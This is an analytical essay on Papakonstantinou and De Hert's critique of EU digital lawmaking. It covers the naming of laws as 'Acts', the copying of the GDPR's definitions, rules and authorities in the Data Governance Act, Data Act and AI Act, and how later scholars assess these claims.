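# Papakonstantinou and De Hert on act-ification, GDPR mimesis and regulatory brutality in EU digital law

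## The authors, their texts and the laws they discuss

Vagelis Papakonstantinou and Paul De Hert, two law professors in Brussels, use the terms act-ification, GDPR mimesis and regulatory brutality for three habits of the European Union when it makes law on digital technology. Between November 2020 and February 2022 the European Commission, the body that drafts EU legislation, proposed five major laws on data sharing, online platforms and artificial intelligence under a programme for a Europe "fit for the digital age". These proposals followed the better-known General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data across the EU since 2018.

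Papakonstantinou and De Hert, in *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU* (2022), make three claims. New digital laws have official short names, which nearly always include the word "Act" (act-ification). Many of these laws imitate the GDPR's definitions, rules and supervisory bodies (GDPR mimesis). The content of the new laws also largely disregards the national legal systems that have to absorb it (regulatory brutality). The authors welcome act-ification, condemn GDPR mimesis, and accept regulatory brutality as a "necessary evil", provided that it does not break the basics of any member state's legal system.

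The three labels first appeared in blog posts, and the authors kept them because readers seemed to understand them immediately. They ask readers to treat the labels as "simple naming conventions" and not to take them literally. "Mimesis" has no artistic or philosophical sense here. They write that nobody could accuse EU law of actual brutality, and they use the word for a mind-set, described earlier by the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, in which the Commission treats legal rules as tools for reaching policy goals. Readers need the warning most for "brutality" because it sounds like the harshest of the three criticisms, although the only practice the authors reject outright is the copying.

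### The authors

Papakonstantinou and De Hert both teach at the Faculty of Law and Criminology of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). Papakonstantinou is Professor of Personal Data Protection Law and directs the university's Cyber and Data Security Lab. According to the lab's biographical page, *Vagelis Papakonstantinou*, he has taken part in legislative and expert committees on data protection laws, including the GDPR, since the early 2000s. He was also an alternate member of the Greek data protection authority from 2016 to 2021, and he practises technology law in Athens and Brussels. De Hert works more broadly on human rights, criminal law, and privacy and technology. According to his LSTS biography, *Paul De Hert*, he is a former director of LSTS, the VUB research group on law, science, technology and society, to which Papakonstantinou also belongs. De Hert also teaches at Tilburg University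 in the Netherlands.

By 2022 Papakonstantinou and De Hert had been writing about the GDPR together for ten years, mostly in its favour. They reviewed the Commission's first draft in *The proposed data protection Regulation replacing Directive 95/46/EC* (2012) and headed their conclusion "a cause for celebration for human rights". Four years later they subtitled their article on the final text, *The new general data protection regulation*, "Still a sound system for the protection of ...". They admire the GDPR, which one of them had worked on in committee, but object to copying it because they doubt whether its model belongs in other laws.

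### Regulations and directives

Two of the three claims depend on the difference between regulations and directives, two of the legal instruments listed in the EU's founding treaties. A regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in all EU countries, according to *EU legal instruments*, a guide on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database. A directive binds countries only to achieve a result. Each country must transpose it, which means passing or amending national law to achieve that result, with some choice about the form and means.

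EU data protection law has taken both forms, first a directive and then a regulation. The 1995 Data Protection Directive set out what protection people should enjoy, and every member state had its own data protection act to put it into effect. These acts diverged, as did the way national authorities applied them. The European Parliament and Council adopted the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) to replace the directive, and explained why in its recitals, the numbered reasons that open every EU law. They wrote that the directive's objectives and principles "remain sound", but that it had not prevented fragmentation and legal uncertainty, and that differences between countries could obstruct the flow of data and distort competition. The GDPR needs no national act to bring it into force, so people and companies across the EU have been able to rely on the same text since 25 May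 2018.

A regulation can leave some choices to the member states, so its contrast with a directive is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Under the GDPR, a child can consent alone to an online service's use of personal data from the age of 16, but national law may lower that age to as little as 13. Member states may also add conditions for the use of genetic, biometric and health data. The Parliament and Council called this a "margin of manoeuvre". How much room a regulation leaves depends on its text, which matters for the charge of brutality because the authors base it in large part on the EU's move from directives to regulations.

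### The GDPR's scheme and where it came from

Papakonstantinou and De Hert describe the features of the GDPR that another law might copy: a special vocabulary, principles and rights built on that vocabulary, and a specialised public agency that oversees the whole scheme.

Under the GDPR, a data subject is an individual whom the data identify or could identify. A controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor handles them on the controller's behalf. When an employer hires an outside firm to run its payroll, the employer is the controller, the payroll firm is the processor and the employees are the data subjects. "Processing" covers nearly anything one can do with data, from collecting to deleting them. The GDPR prohibits the processing of sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or political opinions, unless a listed exception applies.

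Article 5 sets out the principles. Controllers must process data lawfully, fairly and transparently. They must collect data for specified purposes and not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes (purpose limitation), collect no more than they need (data minimisation), keep the data accurate, store them in identifiable form no longer than necessary, and keep them secure. They must also be able to demonstrate compliance with these principles (accountability). Processing also needs one of six legal grounds: consent (the best known), a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task or the controller's legitimate interests.

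Individuals have rights against the controller. They can ask what data it holds and obtain access to them, have errors corrected, have data erased in some circumstances, take their data to another provider (portability), and object to certain uses, such as direct marketing. Controllers have further duties that work as regulatory tools. For instance, they must report a data breach to the authorities within 72 hours where feasible, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Personal data protection* (2016). They must also assess the impact of risky processing in advance and observe limits on sending data outside the EU.

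An independent authority in each member state supervises compliance. In cross-border cases, the "one-stop shop" lets a company deal with the authority of the country where it has its main establishment. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, is responsible for consistency. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Cross-border cases have moved slowly enough that ministers adopted another law in November 2025 to speed them up, according to the Council of the EU's *The general data protection regulation*.

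Very little of the GDPR's scheme dates from 2016. In *Post GDPR EU laws and their GDPR mimesis*, a 2021 post on the European Law Blog, Papakonstantinou and De Hert trace it to the data protection act that the German state of Hesse passed in 1970. Sweden, France and Germany as a whole followed in the 1970s, and most other member states in the 1980s. They say all of these laws had more or less the same arrangement of terms, principles, rights and agencies. By 1995 only Italy and Greece had no such law in effect. The 1995 directive merged what the other member states were already doing. Its one real addition was the Article 29 Working Party, a body in which the national authorities could cooperate and the forerunner of today's European Data Protection Board.

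The GDPR then extended the scheme and adapted it to the internet, which the drafters of the directive had not had to consider. It added data portability and a general duty to report data breaches, and put into legislation a "right to be forgotten" that the EU's Court of Justice had recognised in a 2014 case against Google. It also made the rules far more detailed.

The model that later laws supposedly imitate is some fifty years old, and the GDPR is only its best-known version, so a law that resembles the GDPR may equally resemble its predecessors. European data protection law grew from the bottom up, with national acts first and EU law afterwards. The authors regard that as the normal order in the EU and measure the newer digital laws against it.

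### The laws under discussion

Five laws carry most of the argument.

The Data Governance Act sets conditions for reusing certain protected data held by public bodies. It also regulates intermediaries that help others share data and organisations that collect data donated for the common good ("data altruism"). The Data Act gives users of connected products, from cars to factory machines, access to the data those products generate, and governs who else may obtain that data and on what terms. The Digital Services Act sets out what online intermediaries, such as social networks and marketplaces, must do about illegal content and transparency towards users, with heavier duties for the largest platforms. The Digital Markets Act restricts how "gatekeepers", the few very large companies that control services such as search engines and app stores, may treat the businesses and consumers who depend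 on them. The AI Act bans a few uses of artificial intelligence, imposes safety and documentation requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, and adds lighter duties for some others.

All five laws are regulations. The Commission proposed each one, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, amended and adopted it.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
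| Data Governance Act | 25 November 2020 | 30 May 2022 |
| Digital Services Act | 15 December 2020 | 19 October 2022 |
| Digital Markets Act | 15 December 2020 | 14 September 2022 |
| AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 |
| Data Act | 23 February 2022 | 13 December 2023 |

Papakonstantinou and De Hert also draw on two cybersecurity laws. The NIS Directive of 2016 required member states to build up national cybersecurity authorities and made operators of essential services report serious incidents. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 strengthened the EU's cybersecurity agency and created a framework for certifying digital products.

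Papakonstantinou and De Hert call their choice of laws "highly selective, if not arbitrary", and perhaps self-serving, since it suits their argument. The caveat is fair, because five or seven laws picked by the people who propose the pattern can illustrate it but are weak evidence of how common it is across EU digital law.

None of the five laws in the table had been adopted when the 2022 article appeared on 21 May, though the Data Governance Act followed nine days later. The authors were reading Commission drafts, and when they write of the "EU legislator" they often mean the Commission alone. Parliament and Council later changed the drafts, sometimes a great deal. The AI Act, for example, had 85 articles when the authors analysed it and 113 when it was adopted. Some of their observations therefore hold for the Commission's proposals but need checking against the laws as adopted.

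### From blog posts to book

The argument developed over about three years, beginning with how EU laws are named. On 26 January 2021, Papakonstantinou alone published a post on the European Law Blog about what its title called the "long-overdue" move towards "eponymous" EU legislation. According to a notice from LSTS, the drafts of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, then six weeks old, prompted the post.

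The joint post on mimesis followed on 1 April 2021. In November 2020 the two had criticised the European Parliament's thinking on legal personality for AI, in a post announced by FRC, the VUB's human rights research group. There they had already remarked on how much the Parliament's model for regulating AI felt like the GDPR. The April post developed this comparison, but it came out three weeks before the Commission's own AI proposal, which Verfassungsblog's *Machines Learning the Rule of Law* (2021) dates to 21 April. For AI, the authors therefore had only a Parliament resolution to compare with the GDPR, and they left open whether the Commission would follow it.

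By the time of the third post, on 8 July 2021, the AI draft was out. Here the authors put act-ification and mimesis side by side and added regulatory brutality. (Anyone who looks up the posts through the footnotes of the 2022 article will find 4 January and 7 August given for the two joint ones. The day and the month have changed places.)

The article appeared in the journal *Technology and Regulation* in May 2022 and is Papakonstantinou and De Hert's fullest free-to-read statement of their argument. They describe each of the three traits, place it in legal theory and consider whether it does any good. They also correct some of their earlier claims. In April 2021, for example, they had seen no sign of the GDPR's scheme in the Digital Services Act or the Digital Markets Act, but in the article they concede a partial likeness. They think a "new-found confidence" among those who write EU technology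 law connects the three traits. The Commission used to follow the member states in this field and now leads them.

Routledge published the book, *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU*, on 19 March 2024, three months before the EU adopted the AI Act. It has 138 pages and twelve chapters in four parts. After an introduction, the first three parts cover act-ification, GDPR mimesis and regulatory brutality, with three chapters on each. The fourth part, "A new paradigm for EU law", has two chapters, on the current state of digital technologies in Europe and on a "European way" for the digital age.

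The publisher's abstract repeats much of the article's abstract. In 2022 the authors wrote of phenomena common to "all, or most" new EU laws on digital technology, but the publisher's abstract omits "or most". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the authors count two of their five main laws as largely exceptions to the copying. The contents list also includes a chapter on why regulatory brutality is "a problem". That is blunter than the article's "necessary evil", though a chapter title is weak evidence that the authors have changed their minds.

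## Naming EU laws "Acts" (act-ification)

The full title of an EU law normally gives its type, number, adopting institutions, date and subject. It can run to several lines and rarely includes a name. Around 2020 the Commission began to put names in brackets in the titles of its digital proposals, as in "on harmonised rules on fair access to and use of data (Data Act)". Papakonstantinou and De Hert describe this as a move from "anonymous" to "eponymous" laws.

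Papakonstantinou and De Hert count a name only if it appears in brackets in the official title, next to the description of the subject. This excludes the NIS Directive of 2016, because its title does not contain that name, although the Commission and practitioners have always used it. The Commission left the name out again when it proposed the successor, "NIS 2". A short, simple title is not enough either. In a 2021 blog post, Papakonstantinou and De Hert had included a regulation on cross-border health threats and a directive on the resilience of critical entities, but they withdrew both in the 2022 article because these have plain descriptions and no formal name.

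Act-ification means giving an EU law an official short title and including the word "Act" in it. The short titles came first. The e-commerce directive of 2000, the e-privacy directive of 2002 and the GDPR all had one without the word "Act", but Papakonstantinou and De Hert say such titles used to be rare. From 2020, by their count, the Commission gave one to every new digital proposal except NIS 2. They also noticed that it gave short titles to regulations but not to directives. In 2016, for instance, the EU adopted the GDPR with a short title and a companion directive on police data without one. They suggest that EU lawmakers may think of only regulations as real laws.

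Both patterns weakened within months of the article's publication. *"Acts" and "Laws" of the European Union* (Svobodová, 2024) lists two later proposals from 2022 that do not fit. The AI Liability Directive was a directive with its name in brackets in the title. The Cyber Resilience Act was a regulation, but its proposed title did not include this commonly used name.

### The drafting guide's advice

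The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), which the legal services of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission wrote for drafters of EU legislation, advises using short titles sparingly. Guideline 8 allows a short title "where appropriate", but point 8.4 limits this to cases where it significantly helps the reader. Short titles are less useful in the EU than elsewhere, according to the guide, because EU laws already have numbers, and they create risks for accuracy and coherence. Point 8.5 advises against adding a short title to the full title when a law is adopted, because this makes the title more cumbersome and leaves unclear whether that law and later ones should then use the short form. The guide instead recommends introducing the short name in brackets in the body of any text that refers to the law, like any other abbreviation.

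Papakonstantinou and De Hert reply that the guide offers no justification for its "sweeping condemnation". That is a little unfair, since points 8.4 and 8.5 do give reasons, but the reasons are thin and the two authors have decent answers to most of them. Federal laws in the United States have both numbers and names. The objection about cumbersome titles is odd when the rules already require each title to list the institutions that adopted the law and any other laws it amends, details that help few readers to recognise it. Whether later laws use the short form is trivial compared with the gain in understanding, which is acknowledged in the guide. Papakonstantinou and De Hert also found a slip in the guide. Its example of a short title that arose in practice is the "Single CMO Regulation", a 2007 law on agricultural markets, but that law's full title includes the short title, which point 8.5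 says it should not.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert overstate the conflict when they describe the practice as frowned on in the style guides, "if not squarely forbidden". Guideline 8 permits short titles, and the comments only say what drafters "should" do. The paper also says little about the risk to accuracy, the one objection in the guide that later critics have developed.

### The case for names

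Papakonstantinou and De Hert's own argument is that a law governing large parts of everyday life needs a name the public can remember, though they accept that a law for a closed circle of specialists can have any title. People can rely on a law only if they know that it exists and can refer to it, and few outside the legal profession will remember "Regulation 2016/679".

The shift from directives to regulations makes the need for names more pressing. Before the GDPR, people knew their national data protection act and had little reason to know about the EU directive behind it. Now they have to find the EU text itself. Papakonstantinou and De Hert expect public attention to move from national law to EU law once all the new digital regulations are in force. They call the result a new "European public space" and argue that ordinary people will need names to take part in it.

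Papakonstantinou and De Hert prefer "Act" to the alternatives because they think any European will recognise it as meaning a law, whatever terms their national legal system uses. It also spares people from having to learn the difference between a regulation and a directive. The name has some basis in the EU treaties, which use the term "legislative acts".

The premise about the public is sensible, but Papakonstantinou and De Hert apply it to too many laws. The Digital Markets Act and the Data Governance Act mainly bind particular companies and organisations, so neither has an obvious need for a popular name under their own exception for specialist laws. Heinemann's *Act* (2022), a study of EU short titles across the official languages, notes that the title of the Data Governance Act already included "on European data governance", which is hardly longer than the name in brackets. Heinemann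 suspects that the Commission simply wanted something quotable to match its other digital proposals. As for the public space, a shared name makes it easier to discuss a law across borders, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to do so.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert's only survey evidence is a 2019 Eurobarometer, one of the EU's regular opinion polls, in which more than two thirds of Europeans had heard of the GDPR. They cite it for the claim that "each European" got to know the law by name, which is too strong if nearly a third had not heard of it. A bigger problem is the lack of a comparison, such as how many people had heard of the 1995 directive or of a similar law without an official name, which would help show whether the name made a difference. The GDPR's large fines and the publicity when it took effect in 2018 may explain much of its fame.

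Even if the name made the difference, the GDPR became one of the best-known EU laws with the word "Regulation" in its title, not "Act". The survey therefore gives some support to naming laws, but none to calling them "Acts". It may not even support *official* names, since most people know the law by an abbreviation rather than by its bracketed title, "General Data Protection Regulation". Germans often use "DSGVO", which Heinemann notes is unofficial, and Poles have "RODO". Křepelka (2022), in *Several Acts and One Law*, observes that such abbreviations arise spontaneously and imitate domestic habits. The NIS Directive also became familiar to its users without any name in its title. An official short title probably helps by fixing one form for everyone, but people seem able to name a law themselves once it matters to them.

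### "Act" in other languages

The EU has 24 official languages, and the claim that "Act" means a law to any European depends on what happens to the word in the other 23. Heinemann collected the names in all of them. These are the nouns that five languages use:

| Language | Cybersecurity Act | Data Governance Act, proposed / adopted | AI Act, proposed | European Climate Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
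| German | Rechtsakt (legal act) | Gesetz (statute) / Rechtsakt | Gesetz | Gesetz |
| French | règlement (regulation) | acte / règlement | législation | loi (statute) |
| Spanish | Reglamento (regulation) | Ley (statute) / Reglamento | Ley | Legislación |
| Portuguese | Regulamento (regulation) | Regulamento / Regulamento | Regulamento | Lei (statute) |
| Czech | akt (act) | akt / akt | akt | právní rámec (legal framework) |

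In Portuguese, none of these digital laws is called an "Act". Each is called a regulation, the term the authors hoped to spare readers. The Digital Services Act is also a *règlement* in French. Some translations use a word that looks like "act" but may not mean the same thing. Svobodová explains that in Czech and Slovak, *akt* is a neutral term for a legal act, while the word for a statute, *zákon*, appears in none of the names. She calls this variation across languages "the confusion of tongues".

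Heinemann reports, from an email of April 2022, that a working group of lawyer-linguists from the EU institutions does not favour "act" because some official languages have no suitable equivalent. The group prefers "regulation" or "directive" in short titles. An email is weak evidence of an institutional position, but this one agrees with published guidance. In point 5.3 of the *Joint Practical Guide*, the legal services tell drafters to avoid terms that are too specific to one language or national legal system, because translators then have to approximate. The translation problem is a better argument against "Act" than anything under guideline 8, and Papakonstantinou and De Hert do not answer it. It does not affect their case for giving laws names, since "Data Regulation" would be as easy to remember as "Data Act".

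According to Heinemann, the Commission probably chose "Act" because one department was following its own precedent. The Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology drafted all five of the main digital proposals, and it had already used the word in its 2017 proposal for the Cybersecurity Act. The European Climate Law came from the climate department, which chose differently. If Heinemann is right, the choice of word owes more to one department's habits than to a plan for the whole EU.

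### "European laws" and the type of law behind a name

"Law" would be the obvious alternative, but the founders avoided it in 1957 and wrote of "regulations" and "directives" instead. Some historians regard this as clever understatement, because "law" suggests a sovereign state. The Constitutional Treaty, which the member states signed in October 2004, would have renamed regulations "European laws" and directives "European framework laws", but voters in France and the Netherlands rejected it in referendums. In June 2007 the national leaders agreed to abandon both new terms, along with the word "Constitution", and the Lisbon Treaty kept the old names.

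According to Heinemann, the lawyer-linguists at the Council and the Parliament had the 2004 terms in mind when they checked the European Climate Law's name in each language. The German and French versions keep the words from the failed treaty (*Gesetz* and *loi*), while the Spanish, Italian and Estonian versions use different ones.

Křepelka, a law professor in Brno, thinks the failed terms deserve another chance. He agrees with Papakonstantinou that short names help the public, but is more interested in the words for types of legislation. Many countries have one word for a statute that parliament passes and another for rules that the government makes. The EU uses "regulation" for both, although the directly elected European Parliament helps to adopt the important ones. Křepelka would call these "European laws", and believes this would make EU policy more legitimate. He admits that recent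 crises have made it hard to reform the treaties.

Svobodová, at Charles University in Prague, makes the same recommendation. She accepts that the new names are practical and easy to remember, but objects that they hide the type of law. Her main example is the Soil Monitoring Law, which the Commission proposed in 2023 as a directive. Someone who sees "Law" in the name could reasonably think that it binds people directly, which a directive does not. Papakonstantinou and De Hert count it as an advantage that people need not ask whether a law is a regulation or a directive, but that is an advantage only while all the named laws are regulations. The full title still begins with the type of law, but most people will read only the short title. Under the Constitutional Treaty's scheme, the word "framework" would have marked the difference.

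Svobodová also argues that the EU uses these names because it hopes to set standards for the rest of the world, and that any drift towards a federal state is a side effect. She points out that the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act bind companies wherever they are based, and quotes Ursula von der Leyen, who said in 2019, as a candidate for Commission President, that Europe must lead the transition to "a new digital world". Her explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. A law's reach is weak evidence of why the EU chose its name, and Svobodová also mentions the Interoperable Europe Act, which concerns only public bodies inside the EU.

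### Names outside technology

Papakonstantinou and De Hert wrote that act-ification "seems like a technology-only phenomenon". They found almost no official names in recent laws on finance, consumer protection and energy, though they did not claim to know every field of EU law.

The Animal Health Law is a clear counterexample. The EU adopted it in March 2016, seven weeks before the GDPR and three years before the Cybersecurity Act, and its official title includes the short title. Heinemann traced how the short title was added. The Commission's 2013 proposal didn't have one, although officials used "Animal Health Law" in the accompanying documents. The Council and the Parliament then disagreed over what to call the regulation, and in April 2015 Latvia, which was chairing the Council, offered a compromise title with "Animal Health Law" in brackets. Nobody involved seems to have been acting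 on a theory about public awareness.

The Commission then proposed the European Climate Law in March 2020, months before the first of the five digital proposals. Papakonstantinou and De Hert mention it as a case where the EU chose "law" over "act". In 2023 the Commission put "Act" in the title of a proposal on clean-energy manufacturing, the Net-Zero Industry Act. Svobodová counted eleven official "Acts" and three "Laws", adopted or proposed, up to January 2024. All three Laws concern the environment or animal health, so at least four of the fourteen, including the Net-Zero Industry Act, are not about digital technology. Křepelka adds an older group of official names that use "code", such as the Schengen Borders Code and the Visa Code.

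So the claim is false under Papakonstantinou and De Hert's own definition, which counts any bracketed name. The narrower claim that the EU has used the word "Act" mainly for digital laws still holds.

### Naming practice since 2022

The EU has kept naming its digital laws. The Commission's proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act did not have that name in its title, but the Parliament and the Council added it when they adopted the law in October 2024. In November 2025 the Commission proposed two regulations to amend several digital laws, with the bracketed names "Digital Omnibus" and "Digital Omnibus on AI". Both count as named laws under Papakonstantinou and De Hert's test, although neither name includes "Act".

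The advice to drafters changed more slowly than the practice. The three EU institutions' *Joint Handbook for the Presentation and Drafting of Acts* (2023) still referred drafters to point 8 of the guide for the rules on titles. By then the Parliament and the Council had adopted five laws with "Act" in the official title.

In April 2026, the Commission promised updated guidance and mandatory training for its legal drafters, which gave it an opportunity to revise the advice. Its plans for clearer drafting in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) cover recitals, standard clauses and the merging of older laws, but do not mention short titles. The Commission also wants to make more use of regulations that settle a subject completely, so its drafters may soon have more laws to name.

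## Copying the GDPR's structure (GDPR mimesis)

GDPR mimesis occurs when other EU digital laws imitate the GDPR's way of regulating. In the 2022 article, Papakonstantinou and De Hert divide it into three forms. A law shows definitional mimesis if it defines, under new names, a group of parties like the GDPR's controllers, processors and data subjects, with a decision-maker at one end and passive recipients at the other. Substantive mimesis is similarity in principles and specific rules, such as rights for individuals or controls on sending data abroad. Institutional mimesis is similarity in supervision, usually through a new authority in each member state and a European board to coordinate them.

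Papakonstantinou and De Hert count a law as mimesis only if all three forms are present, because they accept that many unrelated laws define their own terms or create an authority. This rule is sensible, but each of its conditions is loose. Nearly any law that regulates an industry names the parties, gives them duties and puts an authority in charge. Years before the GDPR, EU product safety law already covered manufacturers and importers, set safety requirements and relied on market surveillance authorities. The test can distinguish copying from ordinary law-making only if the similarities are more specific than these.

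### The Data Governance Act

In both 2021 and 2022, Papakonstantinou and De Hert called the Data Governance Act's resemblance to the GDPR "unmissable". They point out that the Commission had other models but wrote a new set of definitions. It could have extended the 2019 Open Data Directive, which covers the reuse of public-sector information, or stayed closer to the FAIR principles (data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable), which it acknowledged as an inspiration.

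Under those definitions, a "data holder" has the right to share certain data or give access to them, and a "data user" obtains access and may use them. In their 2021 European Law Blog post, Papakonstantinou and De Hert matched data holders to the GDPR's data subjects and data users to its controllers. In the 2022 article they matched data holders to controllers and data users to data subjects, without commenting on the reversal.

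Both versions have some merit. The Commission's draft allowed a data holder to be a company or a data subject, so a patient who donates health records fits the 2021 version and a company that shares its customer records fits the 2022 one. Parliament and Council later excluded people from being data holders of data about themselves, which favours the 2022 version. But a data user, typically a business or researcher who wants the data, has little in common with a passive data subject.

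The reversal is a serious problem for the definitional test. If the roles corresponded, swapping them should have turned a match into a mismatch. Papakonstantinou and De Hert found mimesis both times, which suggests that a law can meet the test with little more than two parties and something that passes between them.

Their evidence for substantive mimesis is better, though uneven:

- **Principles.** They compare the conditions for data-sharing services in Article 11 of the draft with the GDPR's data protection principles. One condition stops the provider from using the data for its own purposes, which is close to purpose limitation. Another makes the provider run the service through a separate legal entity, and the GDPR has nothing like that.
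- **Exports.** Article 30 restricts the transfer of data outside the EU, as the GDPR does. The GDPR's restrictions cover personal data and Article 30 extends the idea to other data, so this looks like real borrowing.
- **Records.** Article 18 requires internal records much like those that controllers keep, but only from registered data altruism organisations.
- **Notification.** Providers must notify an authority before they start. Papakonstantinou and De Hert themselves note that this was the system under the 1995 directive and that the GDPR abolished it. It is a likeness to the GDPR's predecessor.

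As examples of institutional mimesis, Papakonstantinou and De Hert cite the national "competent authorities" and the European Data Innovation Board. In 2021 they had added that the innovation board's name recalls the European Data Protection Board, but that it is "no more than an expert body", while the data protection board can take binding decisions. In the 2022 article, they call the parallels obvious and leave out this difference.

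So the case for substantive mimesis is fair, the case for institutional mimesis is partial, and the case for definitional mimesis is weak. Even this law does not meet the rule requiring all three if the rule is read strictly.

### The Data Act and the draft AI Act

The matches that Papakonstantinou and De Hert propose for the parties in each text are as follows.

| Text | Like the controller | Like the processor | Like the data subject |
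|---|---|---|---|
| Data Governance Act, draft (2021 post) | data user | none | data holder |
| Data Governance Act, draft (2022 article) | data holder | none | data user |
| Parliament's AI resolution (2021 post) | developer | deployer | user |
| Data Act, draft (2022 article) | data holder | data recipient | user |
| AI Act, draft (2022 article) | provider | importer, distributor, authorised representative | user |

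The Data Act comes closest to the GDPR in its rights. Users of a connected product can obtain the data it generates and have that data passed to another company, much like the GDPR's rights of access and portability. A data recipient doesn't correspond to a GDPR processor, because a processor acts on the controller's behalf, while a recipient wants the data for its own business. Each member state must designate an authority, and the Data Innovation Board helps with this act too. Papakonstantinou and De Hert concede that some likeness was "perhaps inevitable", since the Data Act also covers personal data.

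Papakonstantinou and De Hert find a larger set of borrowed rules in the draft AI Act. These include an exemption for private use, certification, a register of AI systems, mandatory EU representatives for foreign companies and, "perhaps most importantly", accountability. The draft's institutions, national supervisory authorities and a European AI Board, also resemble the GDPR's.

The match between the definitions fails at its most important point. Papakonstantinou and De Hert describe "users" as the passive recipients, but Article 3(4) of the draft, which they cite for the private-use exemption, defines a user as anyone who operates an AI system under their own authority outside private life. When a bank uses AI to score loan applicants, the user is the bank. The draft gave no role to the applicant, who is in the position of a data subject.

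Kaminski and Selbst recount in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of data, criticised the individual's absence at the time, calling it a "blind spot". Papakonstantinou and De Hert partly concede the point in a footnote, citing the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius for the observation that the draft gave users no rights. Parliament and Council later renamed the user the "deployer", which is much clearer.

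### The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act

In 2021 Papakonstantinou and De Hert found "not a trace" of the GDPR's scheme in the Digital Services Act or the Digital Markets Act, and cited both to show that not every EU digital law copied the GDPR. By 2022 they had noticed that the draft Digital Services Act's system of supervision was similar to the GDPR's. The draft provided for a Digital Services Coordinator in each member state, a procedure for cross-border cases that resembles the GDPR's one-stop shop, and a European Board for Digital Services. They now say that this model "fully qualifies" as institutional mimesis, but still find no definitional or substantive mimesis in either law.

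Papakonstantinou and De Hert call the result "partial" GDPR mimesis, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires all three forms. The evidence also concerns only one of the two laws. The Commission itself enforces the Digital Markets Act, without a network of new national authorities.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert explain the exceptions by path dependency: lawmakers tend to build on the rules they already have. The Digital Services Act extends the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, which had lasted two decades and supplied concepts for online services. That directive had no enforcement mechanism, so the drafters took one from the GDPR. The explanation is convincing for the Digital Services Act but less so for the Digital Markets Act, whose rules for very large companies draw more on competition law.

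Papakonstantinou and De Hert could take this explanation further. If the Commission borrows from the GDPR mainly where older law in the field leaves a gap, one would expect it to base an AI law on product safety rules where those exist and on other sources for the rest. The AI Act roughly fits this pattern.

### Whether protective laws are the ones that copy

Papakonstantinou and De Hert prefer a different general explanation. They think copying occurs in laws that aim primarily to protect individuals from technology, because the GDPR is the obvious model for such laws. They put the Data Governance Act, the Data Act and the AI Act in this group, and say that none of them is mainly about innovation or enlarging the market. As evidence, they note that only three of the draft AI Act's 85 articles dealt with supporting innovation. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, by contrast,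 regulate the provision of services.

The Data Governance Act fits awkwardly in the protective group. In their 2021 post, Papakonstantinou and De Hert quote the Commission's aim "to boost data sharing" and describe the law as a way to make more data available for use. Their view can be defended on the ground that the Commission hoped people and companies would share more if they could trust the intermediaries, and trust requires safeguards. But protection is then a means to more sharing, which supports only a narrower claim, roughly that lawmakers borrow from the GDPR when they need safeguards.

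The other laws can't be neatly divided by aim either. Papakonstantinou and De Hert say that the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act aim to protect consumers, which ought to make them candidates for copying the GDPR. The AI Act's opening article lists the uptake of AI alongside the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and Kaminski and Selbst conclude that uptake is a central priority. Counting the articles on innovation misses this, because a single set of rules for all 27 countries is also meant to help companies sell across borders. Even the GDPR's full title includes the free movement of personal data. Because all of these laws have both protective and market aims, a law's aim is a poor guide to whether its drafters will copy the GDPR.

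### The case against copying

Papakonstantinou and De Hert condemned copying in both texts, but less firmly in 2021, when they thought that definitional mimesis might be unavoidable and that substantive mimesis might give people continuity of protection. Neither concession is in the 2022 article.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert begin with complexity. A single company could be a data holder under the Data Governance Act, a "developer" under the AI Act and a controller or processor under the GDPR, all at once. ("Developer" is the term in the Parliament's resolution, while the Commission's draft uses "provider".) The company's duties under these laws can then overlap, sometimes on the same subject, such as security, where data protection law and cybersecurity law both impose requirements. They also object to the growing number of state agencies, and ask whether the EU's answer to digital technology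 should be so bureaucratic.

Their remaining practical argument is that copying the GDPR's institutions can mislead the public. The GDPR taught people that an agency will hear their complaints and can fine those who infringe their rights. If a later law creates a similar-looking agency without similar powers, people will expect help that they won't get. For this reason, they thought in 2021 that institutional mimesis might cause the most serious problems. They also argue more generally that lawmakers may build on the great work of others but must at some point contribute something of their own.

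Much of this is an argument against having many laws, whether or not they resemble each other. A company would have several legal roles even if each law had an original structure. It would have fewer if the drafters had copied the GDPR more closely and reused the word "controller". The security example has the same weakness, because the overlap comes from two laws regulating the same thing. Agencies could also multiply without any imitation.

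The argument about disappointed expectations is stronger, because there the resemblance itself causes the harm. But it counts only against partial copying. An authority with the GDPR's full powers would not disappoint anyone in this way, so lawmakers could answer the objection by copying more. Papakonstantinou and De Hert do not seem entirely certain themselves. They call mimesis "ultimately a bad thing", but end the article by asking for further studies of whether the GDPR's system is worth replicating.

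### The AI Act as product safety law

Kaminski and Selbst offer a rival account of where the AI Act came from. They describe its rules on high-risk AI, which make up most of the Act, as an application of the EU's New Legislative Framework, a common system for the safety of products such as toys and lifts. Under this system, a manufacturer must show through a "conformity assessment" that a product meets essential requirements, and may then put the CE mark on it and sell it anywhere in the EU. National market surveillance authorities check products already on sale and can order a recall. The AI Act includes importers and distributors because product safety law covers the businesses that bring goods to market.

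In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) call the Act a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights protection. They warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions. On either account, the GDPR is at most one of the AI Act's models.

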